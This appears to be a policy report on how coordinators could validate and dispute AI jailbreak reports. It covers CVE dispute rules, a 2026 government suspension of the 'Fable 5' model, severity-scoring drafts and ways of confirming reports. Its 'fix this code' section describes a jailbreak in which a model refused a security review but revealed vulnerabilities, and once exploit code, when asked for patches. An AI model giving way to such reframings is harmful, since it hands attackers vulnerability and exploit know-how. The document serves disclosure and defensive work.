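Vendors of ordinary software have the same conflict of interest, and the CVE Program has a procedure that accounts for it. The programme authorises nearly 500 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign identifiers to flaws. Many are vendors that assign them to flaws in their own products, but national CSIRTs and coordinators can also be CNAs. An organisation called a Root supervises each CNA, and MITRE runs one of the top-level Roots.

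The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. The next step depends on why it refuses and whether the flaw is already public:

- If the flaw is public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign the identifier.
- If the flaw is not public and the vendor decides that no vulnerability exists, the person who wants the identifier has to start a dispute.
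- If the flaw is not public and the vendor admits that it exists but won't assign an identifier, a requester that is itself a CNA with appropriate scope may assign one without a dispute.

Several of the CVE Program's other rules would help a coordinator with a model flaw. A CNA must not refuse to assign an identifier solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If it can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign one. A vendor must also let people request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict the work needed to assign and publish it, or it loses its right to go first. A vendor that took jailbreak reports only under a strict non-disclosure agreement would probably lose that right.

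Under another rule, which favours the vendor, getting past a detection or mitigation technique that is "inherently imperfect" should not normally count as a vulnerability. A vendor could argue that this covers a safety classifier, which always misses something. A reporter with a universal jailbreak might rely on the rule's exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". The rules don't settle which side would be right.

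The procedure can overturn a refusal. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the programme, discussed an unnamed vendor that initially did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA started a dispute on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The Board agreed that clearer written reasons for such decisions would prevent misunderstandings. It also found that disputes are hard to track because they rely heavily on long email threads.

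Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* describes a dispute that the vendor, curl, won. A reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate if the host name began with a dot. Curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to assign it a CVE identifier, because an attack required a series of very unlikely conditions. The dispute reached curl on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again in May and June, received much the same answer each time, and ruled for curl on 24 June. The dispute took 134 days, about three times CERT/CC's usual embargo.

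MITRE based this decision on what the two sides had submitted. That was reasonable because both sides agreed on how the code behaved and disagreed only about whether that behaviour mattered. With a model flaw, the parties may disagree about whether the behaviour occurs at all. MITRE says that, as the CNA of last resort, it checks for reasonable evidence "to the extent practical", and that a disputed request gets no more resources than any other. A coordinator that takes a jailbreak to MITRE can't expect MITRE to run the trials, so it should bring its own trial records.

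If the disagreement continues after publication, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. Under an earlier version of its dispute policy, the CVE Program (2022) allowed this when a reporter's claim and a vendor's account conflicted and nobody could prove either. It also let a record start out as disputed if the parties agreed that a bug existed but not that it was a vulnerability, and it warned that a patch does not prove there was a vulnerability. Board members explain in the programme podcast *CVE Records States and Tags* that the tag can stay indefinitely.

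Tod Beardsley, a Board member, counted such records in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of the 40,480 records numbered for 2025, 120 carried the tag in early January 2026, and the programme had withdrawn 18 after a dispute. The corresponding figures were 105 and 82 for 2024, and 126 and 17 for 2023. Disputes are therefore rare and often leave the record in place. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that disputing one may be so laborious that few people bother. The figures can't fill the gap in the Bayesian example, because they leave out flaws that vendors refused and nobody pursued.

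The CVE Board has debated whether permanent disputes are acceptable. According to its minutes, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final ruling, while others preferred to keep showing readers both views. For a model flaw, showing both views has a clear advantage when the evidence is a set of trials that a later tester can repeat. At another meeting, the Board considered showing separately whether anyone had validated a flaw and whether anyone disputed it, and sent the subject to its AI working group. A coordinator can already do this in its own notes by printing "12 of 40 trials succeeded on 2 December" beside the vendor's denial.

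## The Fable 5 dispute as a test of who can validate

Curl remained available throughout its 134-day CVE dispute. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in about a day because one party was the US government. No neutral coordinator appears to have taken part.

### From release to suspension and back

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had safety classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

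On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nobody has established why Amazon ran its tests, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026).

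Anthropic received the Commerce Department's export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

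On 26 June the government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic made three promises in exchange: it would tell the government about malicious use, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models.

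### Two accounts of 12 June

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and from unnamed officials. Sacks wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5's cyber abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. By this account, he refused, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also dismissed Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model.

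Anthropic's side describes a shorter conversation. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further explanation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics either, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

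Even by Anthropic's account, the government asked it to act about four hours before the directive arrived. It is less clear whether Anthropic knew what it was supposed to fix. Anthropic said in its statement that evening that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. It had probably had that report for some time, because it had already sent it to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who writes that nobody expected export controls. So Anthropic seems to have known the details of one jailbreak without official confirmation that it was the one the government meant.

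That doubt was reasonable, given how many companies had called. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. Officials may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw. Semafor's sources also mentioned a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not find out the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it.

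### The "fix this code" technique

Moussouris described Amazon's report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities and added new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they then asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 produced patches, and the researchers used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

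A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so its patches revealed much of what it had withheld by refusing. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities.

Anthropic and Moussouris describe the end of the process differently. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, while Moussouris mentions only test scripts. They may well mean the same thing, since a script that proves a patch works often has to trigger the flaw in the unpatched version first.

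A more important difference is how they describe the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's statement of 12 June referred to a demonstration on "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", while Moussouris says some were new and planted. A model may recognise a known flaw from its training text, but it cannot have memorised one researchers have just written. The planted flaws are therefore better evidence that the technique gets Fable 5 to analyse unfamiliar code, although they may have been easy to find.

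### Who tested the technique and who only read about it

Five parties assessed the technique or the safeguards, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department.

| Party | Ties | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Has invested billions in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing and sells its models, but also makes models of its own | Ran the technique on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model |
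| White House and Commerce Department | Regulate Anthropic; the administration is also in a court dispute with it over Pentagon contracts | Received Amazon's report; neither side's account mentions a government test before the directive |
| Anthropic | Vendor | Reviewed the report, compared other models, and built a new classifier |
| Katie Moussouris | Anthropic chose her; she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee | Read the report; describes no tests of her own |
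| CAISI | Belongs to the department that imposed the controls; Anthropic works with it on testing | Tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |

Amazon loses money if Anthropic does badly, which makes its warning more credible, but Amazon's own models might then gain customers.

Moussouris is well qualified to judge a vulnerability report. She co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and set up early bug-bounty programmes for Microsoft and the Pentagon. Her post is good evidence of what Amazon's report contained, but weaker evidence that the results were accurate or complete, because she describes only reading the report and was also campaigning against the export controls.

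The government didn't accept her as a neutral reviewer. Kahn cites an unnamed source in Axios who said that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have contributed to the controls. This suggests that Anthropic gained little by choosing the reviewer on its own, though it doesn't count against her reading of the report.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls that about 100 security professionals signed. The letter argued that GPT-5.5, recent Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could review code in much the same way. According to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Their signatures show what many experts thought of AI and software security in general, so a coordinator shouldn't count them as a hundred confirmations.

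### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic's main argument was that Amazon had obtained nothing special. In its tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the single exploit demonstration succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. Anthropic gave no trial counts or success rates, and it did not say whether each model had to search all the code or received only the relevant part.

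Taken at face value, this is strong evidence about how much the outputs in Amazon's report mattered. Someone who wanted those vulnerabilities could have used another model, in some cases one from a Chinese company that US export controls don't reach. Kahn adds that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos notable, chaining several vulnerabilities into a whole attack by itself.

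But an exercise that every model passes can't show what the strongest one could do that the others couldn't. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic measured what Amazon had done with the bypass, but the government was worried about what else it might make possible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that would address the government's worry:

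1. Choose valuable real-world code, still unpatched, in which Mythos found and exploited a vulnerability that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Ask someone who doesn't know where the vulnerability is to attack the code with Fable 5, using Amazon's technique.
3. Have others try the same with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and compare the results.

If only the people using Fable 5 succeed, the technique gives attackers something new. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a technique that works on one hard target in ten would still fail on ten in a row 35 percent of the time. A tester would need 29 targets for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The tester would also need a supply of serious, unpatched vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has and a CSIRT probably doesn't.

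The comparison is much less useful for deciding whether Fable 5 broke a rule. A model that answers a request it was supposed to refuse has broken the rule, even if other models would have answered too. Anthropic classed the behaviour as a borderline case, meaning that the request was harmless but of a kind its classifiers block as a precaution.

Anthropic has a good case on vulnerability finding. The rule in its post on safeguards covers only flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in this dispute.

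Anthropic's rule on exploits has no such exception. The same post lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. On a plain reading, the one exploit demonstration broke this rule, even though Haiku 4.5 could have written it too. Anthropic might reply that a test for a patch isn't an exploit, or that the researchers did part of the work by hand. A coordinator could have asked Anthropic about this. The coordinator would also need to check what Anthropic had promised at launch, because this detailed list appeared only after the dispute.

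### "Over 99%"

Anthropic did not consider the technique dangerous, but it trained a classifier against it anyway. It says that the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It published no trial count. The number of trials necessary to support the figure at 95 percent confidence depends on how many requests get through:

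| Requests that get through | Trials needed to show that fewer than 1% do |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Five failures in 1,000 attempts would not quite be enough to show that a classifier blocks more than 99 percent, because one that blocks exactly 99 percent would have five or fewer failures about 7 percent of the time.

The word "cases" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic reran only Amazon's own prompts, the figure shows only that the classifier recognises those prompts, which may have been in its training data. A better test would use code that was not in that data and new wordings written by someone who had not seen it. Suppose a tester writes 20 wordings and tries each on 20 pieces of code. If results within a wording have a correlation of 0.1, these 400 trials are only as informative as about 138 independent ones. If no request got through, the tester could rule out success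 rates above about 2 percent, but would need roughly 44 wordings to support Anthropic's figure.

The test should also include ordinary debugging requests, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, but doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was at least partly right about the weakening, but if the 99 percent figure is correct, she was wrong about the fix for this technique.

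A user whose request is blocked may still get an answer, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A tester who looked only at the answers might therefore conclude that the classifier hadn't blocked anything. Here too, the coordinator should use the API without a substitute model and count the classifier's refusals. At the prices assumed earlier, 628 trials, each with 5,000 tokens of code and 1,500 tokens of output, would cost about $40.

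CAISI might have run such a test, but Anthropic's description doesn't establish that it did. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested "both our prior and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". They could have reached that view by trying hundreds of other attacks without using Amazon's technique. Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. This confirms that the government did some review, but not the 99 percent figure. By then, the Commerce Department also had a reason to welcome a favourable result, because it was lifting its own controls.

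In July, Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, ran a more independent test. It tried to jailbreak four vendors' models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are strong in general. It doesn't show how the new classifier handles "fix this code", because a model with no universal jailbreak can still have a narrow bypass.

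### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic outlined one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
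| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models an attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
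| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. After that, the assessor may not lower the level but may raise it, for example if the model has found a critical new vulnerability in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon.

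Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the process at CJS-0. Amazon's technique would presumably get that zero, based on Anthropic's comparison. The other three criteria would then not count, although the technique is now public and seems to work on many kinds of code. The rating would depend on a measurement that the vendor made and described in two sentences.

The baseline for capability gain also changes over time, which is why Anthropic's Log4Shell example rates 0 today. That is sensible when an ordinary scanner does the same job. But a score can also fall because another company has released a better model, even if nobody has fixed the flaw. The draft counts comparable public resources as existing tools, so a capable rival model with weak safeguards could lower the scores of jailbreaks in other companies' models. A coordinator that publishes a score should therefore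 give its date and name the tools used for comparison.

Also under the draft, a jailbreak that a reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, so a coordinator would raise the score by publishing a detailed vulnerability note. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores low for ease of weaponisation, although an attacker with a script may hardly notice the retries.

CNAS had proposed its own four criteria on 26 June. Three of them (universality, unlocks and diffusion) roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and long tasks by an AI agent. The distinction is useful for Fable 5 because UK AISI jailbroke single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the method to agent tasks, according to the model card that CNAS cites.

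Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) called Anthropic's announcement of the draft "likely one of the more consequential AI safety blog posts of the year", though more for its context than its technical detail. It compared the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic also asked for criticism from outside the industry. The draft meets part of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that vendors grade reports by hidden standards, because its criteria are public. But Anthropic proposes to use the scores to decide how it responds to reports, so the vendor would still grade them.

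In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, proposed its own rating. The rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are so close to Anthropic's that the proposal may be a revision of the July draft.

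### What a neutral coordinator could have added

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's outputs came from Fable 5, so nobody disputed their origin, unlike that of Pliny's screenshots. Nobody disputed their recurrence either, although neither side published a success rate. The two sides disagreed about violation and consequence, and more trials of Amazon's prompts would not have settled either question.

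A coordinator could still have helped on the first day by confirming in writing which report the government meant and making sure Anthropic had a copy. That would have removed the confusion over "verbal evidence". It could then have separated two points that both sides combined under the word "jailbreak". The first is that Fable 5 refused to review code for flaws but found them when asked to fix the code. The coordinator could have reported how often this happened, such as in 18 of 20 trials. The second is that nobody had yet tested whether the technique could reach the vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Officials might have suspended the model anyway, because the decision also depended on how much risk they would accept while waiting for that test.

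A coordinator would have had to work very fast. Less than 24 hours passed between Amazon's call on Thursday evening and the directive, while CERT/CC typically takes 24 to 48 hours to answer a request for help. The original Fable 5 was public for less than four days. A coordinator that opened the case on Monday 15 June would have found no model to test, and from 1 July it would have been testing a different classifier. Anthropic could have given it private access to the old version, but until 30 June the directive barred foreign nationals, which would have excluded most of the world's CSIRTs. Mowshowitz reports the same concern about UK AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release.

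The American coordinator CERT/CC is independent of vendors and reporters, but it has ties to the US government, which was a party to this dispute. The Department of Defense sponsors the research centre that houses CERT/CC and had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. If CERT/CC had found the jailbreak serious, Anthropic's supporters could have questioned its independence, much as the administration questioned Moussouris's. Its best answer would have been to publish the prompts' success rates, the comparison models and the grading rule, so that other testers could check the result once Fable 5 was available again.

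## Ways to confirm a report without relying on the vendor

A coordinator that publishes its success rates and grading rule lets other people check its work, but it needs a good report to start from. Better reports are also the easiest improvement to make. A reporter can save a full API response in seconds while the conversation is open, but a month later people outside the vendor may have no way to recover it.

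### FLARE-AI and the standard flaw report

In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman, Appel and 31 others, urged the AI industry to adopt three practices from software security. Outside testers should file flaw reports, vendors should run disclosure programmes that also coordinate reports of flaws shared by several models, and vendors should give testers a safe harbour. The group included lawyers, security experts and social scientists as well as machine-learning researchers (Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*).

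Some of the same people then built a reporting form, FLARE-AI (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing forms and consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Vendors told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where they were. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

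FLARE-AI opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the ordinary process ends and the form directs them to the authorities, because merely possessing such material can be a crime.

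The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, while CERT/CC's form requires 13. Once the reporter selects a product, FLARE-AI links to the relevant policies, which can help the reporter name the rule that the output broke. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found and complained, among other things, that some questions had no "unknown" option. The developers fixed this, which matters for hosted models because an honest reporter often has to answer "unknown" about them.

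FLARE-AI doesn't confirm any of the four claims by itself. A reporter who fills in only the required fields will probably leave out much of what a second tester needs, so the coordinator should expect to ask for the number of attempts, the settings and the raw responses.

FLARE-AI lets the reporter download the finished report as a machine-readable file or choose who should receive it. It keeps no central copy, which removes a target for theft but also means that a coordinator can't search it for earlier reports of the same flaw. When the tool was released on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

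One way to report a flaw is through VINCE, CERT/CC's case system. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and its AI team review each report submitted there and arrange disclosure if the case warrants it. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a vulnerability note. Reports meant for CISA take a different route. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, written before CISA launched its own platform, VINCE-NT, all reports to CISA would have to go through that platform after 17 November 2026.

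No figures on FLARE-AI's use since July appear to be public. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research how it affects the number of reports and the speed at which recipients handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed it in August but said it was at an early stage and depended on vendors choosing to engage.

Sending a report to everyone at once can also interfere with testing, because the vendor may change a classifier before the coordinator has measured the model's original behavior. FLARE-AI lets reporters choose the recipients, so they could send the report to the coordinator first and to the vendor a day or two later. The delay would not be worth it if the flaw were already harming people.

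### Signed transcripts, preserved snapshots and test accounts

Even with a complete report, the coordinator can't be sure that the output is genuine or that the same model is still available. Four kinds of evidence or access would help.

| Option | What it helps to confirm | Cost | Whom the coordinator depends on | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed transcript | Origin of the reporter's output | Very little per answer, once the vendor has built the system | The vendor, at the moment of the answer | No vendor appears to offer it |
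| Recorded retest | Origin and recurrence, for new outputs | An hour or two of staff time, plus the price of the answers | The reporter, who has to repeat the test | Yes |
| Preserved snapshot | Recurrence on the version the reporter used | Storage, plus GPUs during the tests | The vendor, unless the weights are open | For open-weight models |
| Test account with credit | Recurrence; origin of the coordinator's outputs | The vendor pays for the answers | The vendor, which can watch the tests or close the account | For some researchers |

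The vendor's server would sign a transcript by using a secret key to calculate a code from the prompt, the answer, the model's name and the time. Anyone with the matching public key could check the code, and the check would fail if even one word of the answer had been changed. The vendor would sign every answer when sending it, before any dispute, so the signature would be better evidence than a statement made during one. With signed answers, outsiders could have checked for themselves which of Pliny's screenshots came from Fable 5.

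A signature authenticates only the data the vendor signs. If the vendor signed the name of the model the user requested rather than the model that answered, an answer from Opus 4.8 could carry Fable 5's name. Signatures also wouldn't stop a reporter from showing one success and hiding 499 failures.

Bieringer and colleagues mention a more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A vendor could in principle prove that its model produced a certain output while keeping the weights secret. The researchers describe combining such proofs with AI as still at an early stage, so a coordinator can't rely on this method yet.

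In a recorded retest, the reporter repeats the test through a computer that the coordinator controls. The computer forwards each prompt to the vendor's API and keeps a copy of every response, so the reporter can't edit the record or leave out failures. This needs no new technology. For safety, the reporter should use a temporary API key and cancel it afterwards. If the reporter reproduces the flaw this way but the coordinator still can't, the coordinator can compare their complete requests line by line.

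Testing the live model works only while the flaw still exists. To let a coordinator test an older version, the vendor would have to keep a private, unchanged copy, including its system instructions and classifiers, until the case closed. No vendor appears to promise that. Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models shows that storage isn't a serious obstacle, but it doesn't cover classifiers or outside access.

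The computing cost would be modest if the vendor started the copy only for tests. At the $24 an hour assumed earlier for a machine with eight GPUs, 20 hours would cost $480, while running the copy throughout a 45-day embargo would cost $25,920. The coordinator could check that it had received the right copy by comparing the copy's answers with answers it had saved on the day the report arrived.

If the vendor refuses, the coordinator may be able to use a public model as a stand-in. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the mechanism behind an incident and demonstrating it on such a model. Suppose a particular string makes a confidential model repeat its training data. If the same kind of string does this to an open-weight model, other vendors know what to look for in theirs. But the coordinator has to guess the mechanism correctly, and 14 successes in 40 trials on the stand-in would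 show only that the technique works on that model. The coordinator could then publish a warning about the technique, but not a finding about the vendor's product.

Test accounts are the most familiar of these options. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give API credit to researchers who apply, but these suit planned studies better than cases with a deadline. Credit matters little for short prompts, but long agent tasks can cost thousands of dollars to test. For jailbreaks, written permission to send forbidden prompts may matter more than the credit.

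The vendor would know who owned the test account and could treat it differently. The coordinator can check for this by repeating some of the trials from an ordinary account. If the jailbreak worked in 45 of 300 trials on the ordinary account and in none of 40 on the test account, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, because a prompt with a 15 percent success rate fails 40 times in a row only about 0.2 percent of the time.

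### Who else could run the tests

Under CERT/CC's credibility rule, any analyst other than the reporter or the vendor can confirm a report, so the coordinator can ask a third party to test for the flaw.

| Validator | What it could confirm | Who would pay | Ties that matter | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second research team | Recurrence, and consequence if it has the right specialist | Coordinator or a funder | Some teams also work for vendors | Yes |
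| CAISI and the NSA, as CNAS propose | Recurrence and consequence | US government | The government can restrict the model | The agencies do, but the process apparently doesn't |
| Clearinghouse of Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Mainly consequence | Vendors would fund the rewards | Vendors would help write the grading rubric | No |
| Independent body of Bieringer and colleagues | Whether a stand-in model shows the same weakness | Not specified | Needs access to confidential models | No |
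| European Commission | Potentially all four claims | EU | It enforces the AI Act | Its powers apply since August 2026 |

Asking a second research team to repeat the test is the only one of these methods that a coordinator can use right away. For a jailbreak with a short prompt, most of the work is reading the outputs. The coordinator should send the original prompt, the conditions and the grading rule, but not its own results, so that the second team doesn't know what to expect. The teams should also not share an automated grader, because its mistakes would affect both sets of results.

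The team's skill matters more when it fails to reproduce a flaw than when it succeeds. CNAS reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. If testers that skilled can't get a reported technique to work, even after adapting it, their failure is much stronger evidence against the report than twenty failures by someone who has never written a jailbreak. But such teams have ties to vendors and regulators. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for OpenAI and released ones for the EU's AI Office. A coordinator can still use such a team, but it should disclose the connection and, if possible, choose a team that isn't working for the vendor whose model is in question.

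CNAS wants the US government to do this work permanently. Under its June 2026 proposal, CAISI and the NSA would take in new jailbreaks, reproduce each one along with variants of it, try it on other vendors' models and assess the danger. This is the most thorough testing plan of the three proposals. Trying variants would help show whether a vendor had blocked only the reported wording, and testing other models would help show what an attacker gains. However, the same process would authorise public disclosure. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the vendor is ready, but a coordinator that relied on these agencies might need their permission first.

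The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose is closer to an ordinary coordinator. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, grade them by one rubric, and notify all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time under a limited embargo. It would also help reporters publish, pay them, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long vendors take to fix them. Outside specialists would check outputs that seemed serious. The proposal doesn't mention repeated trials or success rates, so the clearinghouse might know no more than the reporter about how often a flaw recurs.

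Vendors would pay the rewards and contribute to the rubric, which gives them some influence. This is less worrying if they pay into a common fund in advance, because no vendor could then save money by having a report rejected. It would be much more worrying if each vendor paid for the reports against its own models, or could leave whenever it disliked the grades.

Bieringer and colleagues want a body that is independent of both governments and vendors to verify claims about confidential systems. For example, it could certify that a stand-in model faithfully reproduces a weakness in the original, without revealing whose model the original was. They doubt that a national agency could do this and point to April 2025, when US funding for MITRE's vulnerability database nearly ran out. They also considered insurance companies, which have an interest in knowing about incidents, but preferred a separate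 organisation with regular audits. They don't say who would fund it or why vendors would open their models to it. Unless vendors have a reason to do so, the body would have no better access than a CSIRT.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without having to persuade the vendor. The Commission can demand documents, request access to a model through an API or other means, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. These powers could answer questions about origin and real data that no outside team can. But the Commission uses them to check compliance with the Act or to investigate large-scale risks, and a jailbreak that breaks only the vendor's own rules may fall under neither purpose. A coordinator can send the Commission its evidence but can't make it open an evaluation, and shouldn't expect an answer within a 45-day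 embargo.

### The clearinghouse of June 2026

The United States now has what is called an AI clearinghouse. On 2 June 2026, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury 30 days to form one with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. In July the White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle and announced that it had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The Treasury runs it, with contributions from CISA and the Department of Defense, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

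Gold Eagle's job is to use AI to look for flaws in software, not to look for flaws in AI. Under the order, it must coordinate "scanning for software vulnerabilities", discover and validate "such vulnerabilities", and get patches to the people who need them. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the remit in the same terms and adds that companies take part voluntarily. A White House official told reporters that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would do some of the searching.

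Some AI cases fit that remit. If ChatGPT mixed up two users' stored data, as Uzonyi suspected, the cause was a programming error that an engineer could patch. The "Time Bandit" jailbreak fits much less well, because the behaviour came from the trained model and its safeguards. Nothing in the order or the launch announcement suggests that the government reads "software vulnerabilities" broadly enough to include such jailbreaks, though someone could plausibly argue that they count because a model is software and CERT/CC has already published jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

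CyberScoop reports that the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, helped build Gold Eagle's intake platform, and Carnegie Mellon University describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as well placed to become part of the government's reporting chain. A jailbreak report could therefore reach people who also work with Gold Eagle, which makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that Gold Eagle has a duty to test it.

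Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts found the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown even within its remit, although they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Luta Security, Moussouris's company, compared a clearinghouse that can't process reports internally to "an organism without a digestive system". This capacity would matter even more for model flaws, since each report may need hundreds of trials and a person to read the results. Gold Eagle would also have a conflict of interest if it handled model flaws, because it relies on the AI vendors' cooperation and uses their models.

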